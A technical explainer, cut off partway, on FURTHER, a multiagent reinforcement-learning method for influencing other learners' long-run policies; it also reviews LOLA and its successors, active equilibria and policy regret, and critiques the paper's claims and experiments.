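# FURTHER: shaping other agents' long-term behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning

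## Agents that learn at the same time, and the earlier method LOLA

FURTHER is a method for training an agent that shares an environment with other agents that are also learning. Kim, Riemer and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The name stands for "FUlly Reinforcing acTive influence witH averagE Reward". Earlier methods for influencing how other agents learn accounted for only a limited number of future learning steps. A FURTHER agent instead maximizes its average reward over the behavior that the others eventually settle into. Kim, Riemer and colleagues claim that FURTHER outperforms the earlier methods in the long term across a range of test games.

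In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which usually gives a probability for each action in each state and is determined by adjustable parameters θ. Learning means changing θ so that the agent collects more reward over time. Most algorithms measure this by the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.96, a common choice in the experiments below, a reward 25 steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward 100 steps away for less than 2% as much. Kim and colleagues define the agent's effective horizon as 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 25 steps in this case.

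A Markov game extends the single-agent setting to several agents. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and everyone's actions, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor. Researchers on cooperation mostly study general-sum games, in which the agents' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. The standard solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. It is a rather weak target for learning. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that most games of any complexity have infinitely many Nash equilibria, some of them arbitrarily bad, so it matters a great deal which one the learners reach.

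Reaching any of them is harder than it would be for a single learner. Each agent's environment includes the other agents, so it keeps changing while they learn, and an action that worked earlier may later fail in the same state. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) gives a minimal example. One player controls a number x and tries to minimize xy, while the other controls y and tries to minimize −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players repeatedly take a small step of size α in the direction that would help them if the other stood still, each round multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + α², so they spiral outward forever.

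The environment changes because the other agents learn from experience, and an agent's own actions are part of that experience. The agent can therefore choose its actions partly to influence how the others learn. Researchers call this opponent shaping, and they use "opponent" for any other agent, friendly or not.

### Why naive learners defect

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and receive these rewards (A's first, then B's):

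| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each player gets exactly 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium in a single round, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. If the game goes on indefinitely, there are other equilibria. In the best known, both players use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. They each earn −1 per step, while two players who always defect each earn −2.

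A naive learner is an agent that improves its own policy while treating the other agents as fixed. When two naive learners play the repeated game from random starting policies, they usually end in mutual defection. To see why, suppose that B reacts only to A's last move, and that cooperation by A raises B's chance of cooperating in the next round by d. Cooperating once lowers A's payoff by 1 now. It raises A's expected payoff in the next round by 2d, since B's cooperation is worth 2 to A, and discounting reduces this gain to 2γd. With γ = 0.96, A benefits from cooperating only if d is above 0.52. Tit-for-tat has d = 1, but a policy with randomly drawn parameters will usually have a much smaller d. So A learns to defect, B does the same for the same reason, and once both always defect, neither can gain by changing its policy alone. Nothing pushes a naive learner toward tit-for-tat either,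 because much of the benefit of answering defection with defection comes from what the other player learns from it, and a naive learner ignores that benefit.

This is a strong tendency, but it has exceptions. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state. They proved that two players who share one such table can move from always defecting to a cooperative policy called Pavlov (repeat a move that went well, switch after one that went badly), provided that the initial estimates for cooperation are optimistic enough. The theorem also requires the discount factor γ to exceed the gain from betraying a cooperator divided by the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With the rewards in the table above, that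 ratio is 1, so the theorem does not apply to this version of the game for any discount factor below 1. It still shows that the payoffs, the starting values and the learning algorithm all affect whether learners that do not model each other cooperate.

### How LOLA works

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed LOLA, the first well-known method of opponent shaping. The work came from OpenAI and the University of Oxford. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to model other minds* (2017), called it "a small step towards agents that model other minds".

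Write V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the discounted return that agent 1 can expect when the two agents' policies have parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and V₂ for agent 2's return. Write ∇₁ for the gradient with respect to θ₁, that is, the direction in which a small change of θ₁ raises a quantity fastest, and ∇₂ likewise for θ₂. A naive learner with step size δ updates its parameters by

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

A LOLA agent begins by predicting the other agent's next move in parameter space. It supposes that agent 2 is a naive learner with step size η, whose next step will be

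Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

It then improves the return it will get after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), in place of its current return. For a small step this is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

The crucial point is that Δθ₂ itself depends on θ₁, because what agent 2 learns depends on how agent 1 behaves. Foerster and colleagues differentiate through this dependence (and, for simplicity, ignore the way ∇₂V₁ depends on θ₁), which gives the LOLA update:

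θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first added term is the ordinary naive step. The second is a second-order term, meaning it contains a derivative of a derivative, and it has two factors. ∇₂V₁ measures which changes in agent 2's policy would benefit agent 1. ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would change agent 2's next learning step. Their product moves agent 1's parameters so that agent 2, by following its own interest, learns behavior that benefits agent 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 gains when agent 2 cooperates more, and agent 2 learns to cooperate more if agent 1 makes its own cooperation conditional on it. The second-order term can lead agent 1 to this kind of conditional cooperation, as in tit-for-tat, without anyone programming it in.

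Letcher and colleagues compared LOLA with LookAhead, an older rule that also anticipates the other agent's next learning step but treats that step as fixed. LookAhead agents mostly defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so prediction alone is not enough to produce cooperation.

### What LOLA achieved

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents 50 times on the repeated game. The policies remembered only the previous round, so each consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible previous outcomes. With policies this simple, the returns and their derivatives can be calculated exactly. LOLA pairs played tit-for-tat in 81.0% of cases and earned −1.06 per step, compared with 20.8% and −1.98 for naive pairs. The rewards are a more reliable measure of cooperation than the tit-for-tat percentages. If one naive pair in five had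 sustained cooperation, the naive average would have been about −1.8, so the 20.8% must include policies that resemble tit-for-tat without producing its results. When the agents had to estimate the derivatives from sampled play, LOLA's figures fell to 66.4% and −1.17.

The effect also appeared in a more complex task, the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of color. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own color, and this share fell to about 60% when they had to infer the other agent's policy from its actions instead of reading its parameters.

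Foerster and colleagues' pairing of a LOLA agent with a naive learner is more informative about cooperation and exploitation. The LOLA agent earned −1.28 per step and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners, who earned −1.99 each in the same experiment, but the LOLA agent gained more. Two LOLA agents did better still, at −1.04 each. So the naive learner benefits from being shaped, but earns less than it would if it were also a LOLA agent. An agent built to shape LOLA agents in turn gained nothing from the extra sophistication. It earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, which earned −1.14.

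### Where LOLA falls short

LOLA has a weakness when both agents use it, because each wrongly models the other as a naive learner. Letcher and colleagues illustrated this with a tandem bicycle whose two riders face in opposite directions. They pedal with forces x and y, and the bicycle moves smoothly only if x is close to −y, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forward. The riders try to minimize (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y, respectively. Naive learners can settle anywhere on the line x + y = 1. Two LOLA agents cannot stay on that line, because each pedals harder on the prediction that the other will give way. Both end up worse off, whatever the step size. Letcher and colleagues called this behavior "arrogant". Their remedy weakens the shaping term where it would prevent convergence, and the resulting method still finds tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA does.

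LOLA wrongly assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, and people had blamed this assumption for LOLA's arrogant behavior. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation in *COLA* by removing the assumption. An agent could model the other as a LOLA agent, which models the first as a LOLA agent, and so on, but this regress does not always converge. COLA (Consistent LOLA) instead trains two neural networks, one for each agent's update, until each network's output is the correct shaping step given the output of the other. The resulting updates converge under a wider range of assumed learning rates than LOLA's. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the outcome depended on that rate. At a low rate, COLA agents defected, as did agents using all the other methods tested. At a high rate, they learned a noisier strategy similar to tit-for-tat, with close to the best total reward.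 Willi and colleagues also proved that consistent agents can still be arrogant in the tandem game, so correcting the false assumption is not enough to prevent that behavior.

Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found a different problem: a single LOLA update can turn two neural networks that represent exactly the same policy with different weights into very different policies. This affects the final outcome as well as the speed of learning. LOLA reliably found tit-for-tat when the policy was a plain table of probabilities, but often ended in defection when a neural network represented the same kind of policy, and failed completely after a change of coordinates in the table. Their solution, POLA (proximal LOLA), penalizes each update by how much it changes the agent's behavior, whereas LOLA in effect penalizes the change in its parameters.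 An ideal POLA update depends only on the policies themselves. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, but approximate versions learned reciprocal cooperation much more often than LOLA, including with networks that remember the whole history of play, though they needed many more simulated games per update. POLA does not make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent, and COLA remains sensitive to parameterization.

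All of these methods also need a lot of information about the opponent. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* that LOLA's hand-derived successors require the opponent's payoffs and learning rule, and either its parameters or a model fitted to its actions. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) have since obtained cooperation without hard-coded assumptions about how the other agents learn.

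LOLA's remaining fault, which led to FURTHER, is that it looks only one learning step ahead. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) still lists this among LOLA's main limitations. An agent that evaluates its influence this way will pass over any course of action that lowers its reward through many of the other agent's updates and raises it only afterward.

Meulemans and colleagues later tested the obvious remedy, which is to simulate more steps. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of agents using an improved version of LOLA cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead. When they looked many steps ahead, their rewards fell because each tried to extort the other, that is, to make cooperation the other's best option while keeping more than an equal share. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to where the simulation starts. Each agent simulates a naive learner that begins with the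 other LOLA agent's actual parameters. After a few steps, the simulated learner still resembles that agent, which is hard to exploit, but after many it has become an ordinary naive learner, and extorting it looks profitable. When they froze a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and paired it with a new naive learner, the policy did extort that learner. Looking further ahead therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation, at least when the simulated learner differs from the one the agent will actually face.

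Kim and colleagues object to looking ahead any fixed number of steps, because this covers only policies that the other agents pass through while they are still learning. A discounted return has much the same limitation, since it gives almost no weight to the distant future. They ask instead how an agent should behave if only the other agents' final policies mattered.

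## What the theory defines and proves

An ordinary Markov game doesn't model how agents learn, so an agent that plans within one has to assume that the others will keep their current policies. Kim and colleagues therefore extend it to an active Markov game, which adds policy parameters θ and an update function U for each agent. U gives the probability of each possible new set of parameters, given the agent's current parameters and its latest experience.

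When two agents in state s choose actions a₁ and a₂, they receive rewards r₁ and r₂ and move to state s′. Agent 2's experience of this step is τ₂ = (s, a₁, a₂, r₂, s′), and U₂(θ₂′ | θ₂, τ₂) is the probability that this experience changes its policy parameters from θ₂ to θ₂′. Agent 1's action influences this update because it is part of τ₂ and also affects r₂ and s′. The new parameters determine how agent 2 acts afterward, which affects agent 1's later rewards.

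If agent 1 keeps its policy fixed, θ₂ is in effect part of the state, because the probabilities for the next pair (s′, θ₂′) depend only on the current pair (s, θ₂). The multiagent problem becomes a single-agent problem with a larger state, and much of the theory applies known single-agent results to it. This works only if the update function uses just the current parameters and the latest experience. Q-learning qualifies if θ₂ is its table of estimates. An algorithm that also replays stored experience qualifies only if θ₂ includes that experience.

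### Average reward over the limiting policies

Kim and colleagues describe the eventual behavior of such a system with a stationary k-periodic distribution, in which the probability of each combination of state and policies depends only on the position within a cycle of k steps. With k = 1, the probabilities no longer change, as when both agents have finished learning. With k = 2, the agents might alternate forever between two pairs of policies. Kim and colleagues also let k go to infinity to include learning that never repeats, though the definition then excludes almost nothing.

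Agent 1's objective is its average reward

ρ₁ = lim (T→∞) (1/T) · E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T],

where E is the expected value and r_t is here agent 1's reward at step t. As T grows, the share of any finite stretch of steps in this average shrinks to nothing. What remains is the mean reward over the k steps of the final cycle. In the full version of the objective, agent 1 chooses both its policy and its update function to make ρ₁ as large as possible.

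The game Bach or Stravinsky illustrates the difference from a discounted return. Two people want to go to a concert together, but agent 1 prefers Bach (B) and agent 2 prefers Stravinsky (S):

| | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays S |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays B | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 plays S | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The following calculation uses these payoffs but is not in Kim and colleagues' paper. Suppose that agent 2 has learned to play S and will switch permanently to B after agent 1 has played B for W steps. If agent 1 concedes, it earns 1 per step forever, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). If it holds out by playing B, it earns 0 for W steps and 2 per step afterward, for a discounted total of 2γ^W/(1 − γ). Holding out is better only if γ^W is greater than 1/2. Agent 1 should therefore hold out if W is at most 6 when γ = 0.9, or at most 68 when γ = 0.99, and otherwise concede immediately.

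An agent that maximizes average reward compares 1 with 2 and holds out for any finite W, be it ten steps or a million.

Agent 2 ends up earning 1 per step instead of the 2 it would have earned if agent 1 had conceded. The total is 3 in both cases, so agent 1's patience only moves reward from one agent to the other. The objective does not favor mutually beneficial influence, such as teaching the other player to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. It can also lead to a deadlock in which both agents earn 0, because if both maximize average reward and each expects the other to switch eventually, neither has a reason to concede first.

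### The value function and the policy gradient

Ignoring finite delays has a cost. A policy that brings agent 2 around in ten steps and one that takes ten million steps both have ρ₁ = 2. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this. They consider it an advantage for defining equilibria, since any route to the best limiting behavior is acceptable "even if the convergence rate is slow". For training they use a finer measure, the differential value function, which adds up how far each reward lies above or below the average:

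v₁(s, θ₂) = E[(r₀ − ρ₁) + (r₁ − ρ₁) + (r₂ − ρ₁) + …],

starting from state s and the other agent's parameters θ₂. In the example, each step of waiting contributes 0 − 2 = −2 and every later step contributes 0, so the value of holding out is −2W. That is −20 for the short wait and −20 million for the long one.

Proposition 2 in their paper is a Bellman equation for this function, that is, an equation linking the value of a situation to the value of the next one:

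v₁(s, θ₂) = E[r₁ − ρ₁ + v₁(s′, θ₂′)].

With n steps of waiting left in the example, the equation becomes −2n = 0 − 2 − 2(n − 1). An agent can use it to estimate v₁ from single steps, without waiting to see the whole future. Unlike the ordinary single-agent version, the equation has θ₂′ on the right-hand side, so an action that lowers reward now can still have a high value if it moves agent 2's parameters in a useful direction. The definition has a gap for cycles. If the rewards alternate between 2 and 0, the running sum of differences also alternates and never converges, so the definition requires some further averaging when k is greater than 1.

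Proposition 3 gives the gradient of ρ₁ with respect to agent 1's policy parameters. Let q₁(s, θ₂, a₁, a₂) be the expected value of r₁ − ρ₁ + v₁(s′, θ₂′) once both agents have chosen their actions. Then

∇ρ₁ = average of Σ ∇π₁(a₁ | s) · q₁(s, θ₂, a₁, a₂),

where π₁(a₁ | s) is the probability that agent 1 takes action a₁ in state s, the sum runs over agent 1's actions, and the average runs over agent 2's actions and the limiting distribution of states and policies. In other words, agent 1 should make an action more likely where its q₁ is high. To derive this, Kim and colleagues differentiate the Bellman equation and average the result over the limiting distribution. The gradient of v₁ then appears twice, once for the present situation and once for the next. The two averages are equal, because over a full cycle the distribution of next situations is the same as that of present ones, and they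 cancel.

This formula includes agent 1's effect on agent 2's learning through q₁, which agent 1 can estimate from experience. Unlike LOLA's update, it contains no derivative of agent 2's learning step.

The formula assumes that agent 1's policy stays fixed while agent 2 keeps learning. Kim and colleagues would ideally optimize agent 1's update function too, but they consider this computationally intractable. The formula is the gradient of ρ₁ alone, so it does not reward settling sooner. The differential values help with this only if training includes situations from before the system settles, as it does in their practical method.

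### Dependence on the starting point

Both propositions treat ρ₁ as a single number, but the limiting behavior can depend on where the agents start. Kim and colleagues show this in the prisoner's dilemma by computing the best average reward that agent 1 could reach against a Q-learner, for many different initial estimates in the Q-learner's table. When the Q-learner was greedy, always choosing the action with the higher current estimate, agent 1 could reach a high average reward from some initial estimates but only −2, the payoff for permanent mutual defection, from others. This is probably because a greedy learner that starts with a low enough estimate for cooperation never tries it, and so never learns that agent 1 would reward it.

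The dependence disappeared when the Q-learner explored, trying every action infinitely often while its choices gradually became greedy. Proposition 1 generalizes this. It applies if every state of the environment can lead to every other, if noise in the update functions allows every agent's policy to change into any other policy in a finite number of steps, and if this noise fades to zero over time. The system then has exactly one limiting distribution, which Kim and colleagues call jointly stable, whatever the initial state and policies. If only agent 1's updates are noisy, the limiting distribution no longer depends on agent 1's starting policy but still depends on agent 2's.

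To prove uniqueness, Kim and colleagues rely on a result from Wicks and Greenwald's *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning* (2005). That result concerns systems with finitely many states, whereas the parameters of a neural network vary continuously, at least in principle. Wicks and Greenwald also fix the amount of noise, find the long-run distribution for that amount, and only then consider smaller and smaller amounts. Kim and colleagues instead let the noise shrink within a single run, and if it shrinks too fast, the run can get stuck near its starting point. Their proof also checks states and policies separately, which doesn't guarantee that every combination of the two occurs. For example, if the state and the policy both switch between two values at every step, each takes both values, but half of the combinations never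 occur. Noise that sometimes leaves a policy unchanged would exclude this case.

A unique limit is not necessarily a good one. Wicks and Greenwald describe Young's result that, in coordination games with two players and two actions, vanishing noise always selects the "risk-dominant" equilibrium under certain assumptions about learning. This is roughly the equilibrium whose action is safer for a player who doesn't know what the other will do. Both players may earn less there than in the other equilibrium. Kim and colleagues claim that the best active equilibria remain after the restriction to jointly stable distributions, but they support this with a Venn diagram, not a proof.

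### Is an active equilibrium better than a Nash equilibrium?

An active equilibrium is a set of policies and update functions in which no agent can raise its average reward by changing its own. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the policies never change. A single far-sighted agent will not necessarily bring about an active equilibrium, because the other agents may use poor learning rules. Kim and colleagues point out that the far-sighted agent may even aim for a higher reward than any equilibrium would give it, so it could exploit the others.

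*Game-Theoretical Perspectives on Active Equilibria*, a follow-up paper by Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), argues that active equilibria are the preferable concept for agents that learn. It claims that because Nash equilibria are special cases of active equilibria, the lower bound on the performance of active equilibria is the upper bound for the other concepts. This does not follow, because two agents that always defect and never update form a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and therefore also an active one. The inclusion guarantees only that the best active equilibrium is at least as good as the best Nash equilibrium.

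The rest of the paper's evidence comes from three small games. In odd rounds of the periodic game, the agents earn 2 each if both play A and 1 each if both play B. These rewards are swapped in even rounds. The table gives the average rewards per round.

| Game | Nash equilibria with fixed policies | Proposed active equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −2 each | −1 each (tit-for-tat) |
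| Bach or Stravinsky | 2 and 1, or 1 and 2, or 2/3 each | 3/2 each (alternating) |
| Periodic game | 3/2 each | 2 each (alternating) |

Kim and colleagues report an average of 2/3 for the Nash equilibria of the periodic game. The average from their payoff tables is (2 + 1)/2 = 3/2, so the active equilibrium still has an advantage, but a much smaller one than the paper suggests.

The prisoner's dilemma example has a more serious problem. Kim and colleagues offer tit-for-tat as an active equilibrium of a game with a finite number of rounds. But in the last round, a player facing tit-for-tat earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating, and the opponent has no later round in which to retaliate, so tit-for-tat is not stable in this game. It is stable under the average over infinitely many rounds that defines an active equilibrium. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection then earns an average of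 −2 per round, alternating between defection and cooperation earns −1.5, and constant cooperation earns −1. However, tit-for-tat is also an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the infinite game, which Kim and colleagues set aside because its infinitely many Nash equilibria make a comparison impossible.

The comparison is also uneven. The Nash players must use the same policy in every round, whatever has happened, while the active players' update function turns the last round's moves into the next move, which amounts to a strategy with one round of memory. If the Nash players can also base their moves on past rounds, alternating in Bach or Stravinsky becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium, since neither player gains by deviating in any round. Kim and colleagues themselves describe the result as "a more fair and efficient Nash equilibrium". It is fairer, but the total payoff of 3 per round is no higher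 than when one player always gets its way. In the periodic game, players who know whether the round is odd or even can also earn 2 each in a Nash equilibrium. All three games show that memory is useful, but not that active equilibria are better than Nash equilibria between players with the same memory.

### How hard it is to learn against adaptive opponents

The three propositions describe the best policy against given update functions, but not how long an agent that doesn't know those functions needs to find it. Research on regret addresses this problem. Regret is the difference between what the best fixed policy would have earned and what the learner earned. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round approaches zero.

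The traditional measure, external regret, assumes that the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the learner did, which is misleading when the opponent reacts. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, give an example from a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs. Two players who keep external regret low end up defecting and earn 0.2 per round, while two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6. Yet the tit-for-tat players' external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because always defecting would have earned more against an opponent that kept cooperating whatever they did.

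Policy regret takes the opponent's reaction into account. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, define it over T episodes as

PR(T) = max over π of Σ [V(π, f_t(π, …, π)) − V(π_t, f_t(π₁, …, π_t))].

Here π_t is the learner's policy in episode t, f_t gives the opponent's response to all the policies so far, V is the learner's expected reward in one episode, and the sum runs over the episodes. The first term is what the learner would have earned by using the same policy π from the start, with the opponent responding to π.

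Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that three kinds of opponent make efficient learning impossible in general:

- An opponent with unlimited memory can punish the learner forever for its very first policy. Policy regret then grows in proportion to T, although external regret in the same example is zero.
- An opponent whose response rule changes arbitrarily from one episode to the next can force the learner to play exponentially many episodes, even if the opponent remembers nothing.
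- An opponent with a short memory and an unchanging rule can still respond well to one particular policy and badly to all others. The learner may have to try every policy. With 2 actions, 10 states and 5 steps per episode, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about a quadrillion.

The assumptions behind FURTHER exclude the first two cases. One assumption is that noise can always turn one policy into any other, so an opponent cannot punish a past move forever. The other is that the update functions do not change over time. Neither assumption excludes the third case. The opponent's hidden parameters could respond only after agent 1 has made a long series of moves in the right order, like a combination lock. Proposition 1 would still guarantee a unique limit, but agent 1 might take impractically long to discover how to influence it.

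Nguyen-Tang and Arora's positive results therefore require the opponent to be "consistent" as well as forgetful and unchanging, meaning that if two of the learner's policies agree in a given state at a given step, the opponent responds to both in the same way there. Policy regret then grows only with the square root of T, although their algorithms search through the whole set of policies and are not computationally efficient. When the opponent remembers several episodes, the learner repeats each new policy a few times before collecting data, because at first the opponent is still reacting to the previous one. The learner also has to change policy rarely. Similarly, when agent 1 holds out in Bach or Stravinsky, it learns what its policy is worth only after agent 2 has had time to respond.

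Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtains the same square-root growth when the learner sees only part of the state, and proves that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on T. The analysis assumes that the opponent's response varies smoothly with the learner's policy. It also covers opponents whose memory never ends but fades geometrically. These are closer to real learning agents, whose parameters carry traces of all their experience. Smoothness is harder to assume, since a greedy Q-learner can switch actions after a tiny change in its estimates.

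Liu and colleagues show that in repeated games, both the opponent and the policies used to measure the learner's regret must forget some of the past. Limiting memory to a fixed number of rounds is not enough, because a player can encode older events in its recent moves. They therefore require the influence of older rounds to fade exponentially. When all players minimize this kind of regret, they can learn certain equilibria that remain stable after any history of play. In experiments on games such as the stag hunt, where two hunters do best together but each can get a smaller catch alone, minimizing this regret led to more cooperative outcomes with higher rewards.

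## How the algorithm works and what its experiments found

The policy gradient for FURTHER depends on agent 2's policy parameters θ₂, which agent 1 normally can't see. Kim and colleagues therefore use an inference module to estimate agent 2's current policy and how it changes, and a reinforcement learning module to choose actions based on this estimate. The estimate is a latent strategy z₂, which stands in for θ₂ and consists of five numbers in the simple games below and ten in the larger ones.

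The reinforcement learning module builds on soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that trains a policy (the actor) and a network that estimates the value of actions (the critic). "Soft" refers to a bonus the agent receives for keeping its choices somewhat random, so it keeps exploring.

### One training step

At each time step, agent 1 goes through the following sequence:

1. It observes the state s and draws an action a₁ from its policy π₁(a₁ | s, z₂). It can therefore act differently in the same state if its guess about agent 2 has changed.
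2. It observes agent 2's action a₂, its own reward r₁ and the next state s′.
3. A neural network called the encoder takes z₂ and this latest experience and predicts agent 2's next latent strategy, z₂′. The encoder thus does the work of agent 2's unknown update function. A second network, the decoder, checks the guesses by predicting agent 2's action from the state and the latent strategy. Training adjusts both networks to make the actions that agent 2 really took more probable.
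4. It stores s, z₂, both actions, r₁, s′ and z₂′ in a memory called the replay buffer.
5. It draws a batch of stored experiences and moves the critic's estimate q₁(s, z₂, a₁, a₂) toward the target r₁ − ρ₁ + v₁(s′, z₂′). Here v₁ is the critic's average estimate over both agents' possible next actions, plus the bonus for randomness.
6. It updates its policy to make actions with high q₁ more likely, again with the bonus for randomness.

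The encoder outputs a probability distribution, from which agent 1 draws z₂′. Kim and colleagues also train the encoder with a small penalty on the distance between each new distribution and the previous one. This discourages abrupt changes in the guess, since most learners change their policies gradually.

Agent 1 learns the average reward ρ₁ as a single number, which it adjusts using the same error that trains the critic. If an experience turns out better than the critic predicted, ρ₁ goes up. Because v₁ includes the bonus for randomness, ρ₁ in practice estimates the average reward plus the average bonus, so the training objective differs slightly from the one in the theory.

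The critic's target comes from the theory's Bellman equation, with z₂ in place of θ₂. In Bach or Stravinsky, playing B against S earns 0, but the critic's value estimate for playing B still rises if it has learned that latent strategies like z₂′ tend to come before the other agent switches to B.

### What the agent must observe, and what it takes for granted

Agent 1 needs to see the state, the other agents' actions and its own reward, but not the other agents' parameters, rewards or learning rules. These requirements are much weaker than LOLA's, though in many real situations the other agents' actions are only partly visible. Each agent can train separately.

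The algorithm makes two simplifications. Like the policy gradient, it treats agent 1's policy as fixed, although agent 1 keeps updating it. This is probably a fair approximation against an opponent that learns much faster than agent 1, but a poor one in self-play, where both agents change at the same speed. Kim and colleagues also set the period k to 1, which assumes that the other agents settle into constant behavior rather than a repeating cycle. They describe how to extend the method to longer cycles by training on k consecutive steps at once, but did not test this. In MIT News' *A far-sighted approach to machine learning* (2022), lead author Dong-Ki Kim said the team had to "make some assumptions to get it to work in practice".

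### The methods that FURTHER competed against

Kim and colleagues mainly compare FURTHER with LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), which Xie, Losey and colleagues designed for robots that meet the same partner repeatedly (*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, 2020). Like FURTHER, LILI has an encoder, a decoder and a latent strategy. In one test, two robot arms played air hockey, and the LILI agent learned to lead its opponent to aim where the agent could block best.

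The FURTHER experiments use a version of LILI that differs from FURTHER only in its critic's target, which is the discounted r₁ + γv₁(s′, z₂′) instead of r₁ − ρ₁ + v₁(s′, z₂′). This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the objective, but it doesn't test LILI as Xie and colleagues built it. In the original, the partner's strategy changes only between interactions, the decoder reconstructs the next states and rewards instead of the partner's actions, and the discount applies once per interaction instead of once per step. If an interaction lasts 50 steps, γ = 0.99 gives the original an effective horizon of 100 interactions, or 5,000 steps, compared with 100 steps for Kim and colleagues' version.

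Another difference, in how the encoder is trained, could affect both methods in the FURTHER experiments. Xie and colleagues train the encoder partly on the critic's errors, whereas Kim and colleagues train it only to help the decoder predict actions. A Q-learner that is about to switch from S to B still plays S, as it did at the beginning, so until it switches, a latent strategy that ignores its progress predicts its actions as well as one that tracks that progress. The encoder may therefore be slow to learn the information agent 1 needs to know that waiting is working. This is a guess, because Kim and colleagues do not report what the latent strategies contained.

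Xie and colleagues also warn that their central assumption, that the other agent has a predictable strategy, may fail when that agent is a reinforcement learner. All the opponents and partners in the FURTHER experiments are reinforcement learners.

The second comparison is with MASAC, a multiagent version of soft actor-critic. Kim and colleagues take it from *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2018), which trains separate policies using centrally computed critics. MASAC has access to the other agents' policies during training but treats them as fixed. It also discounts future rewards. The difference between LILI and MASAC therefore mostly reflects the value of modeling how others learn, and the difference between FURTHER and LILI reflects the change of objective.

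Kim and colleagues ran each experiment with 20 random seeds, that is, 20 times from different random starting conditions, and plotted the mean with a 95% confidence interval. They tested five settings:

| Test | FURTHER's partner or opponent | Relation between their interests |
|---|---|---|
| Bach or Stravinsky | Q-learner | Both want to coordinate, but on different actions |
| Coordination game | Another FURTHER agent | Identical |
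| Matching pennies | LILI or MASAC | Opposed |
| RoboSumo | LILI or MASAC | Opposed, since only one can win |
| Battle, 25 against 25 | A team of LILI agents | Shared within a team, opposed between teams |

### Bach or Stravinsky: is patience the reason?

In the first test, agent 1 prefers that both agents choose Bach, but the Q-learner's initial estimates favor Stravinsky. Over 40,000 steps, FURTHER consistently got the Q-learner to switch to Bach and earned 2 per step, a gain that came entirely at the Q-learner's expense. LILI often ended up with Stravinsky and a reward of 1, and MASAC did worst.

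Kim and colleagues explain LILI's result by impatience: an agent that discounts would rather concede than wait. The Q-learner's settings make this doubtful, according to a calculation that is not in their paper. The Q-learner has a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. As long as it prefers S, each round of S against B changes its estimate for S to

Q(S) + 0.5 · [0 + 0.9 · Q(S) − Q(S)] = 0.95 · Q(S).

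The estimate for S falls by 5% per step. Kim and colleagues say only that the initial estimates favor S. If they are 20 for S and 10 for B, the discounted values of earning 2 or 1 forever, the estimate for S drops below the one for B after 14 steps. A Q-learner that keeps separate estimates for each outcome of the previous round has to unlearn S twice, which takes about 38 steps, and agent 1 already earns 2 in many of them.

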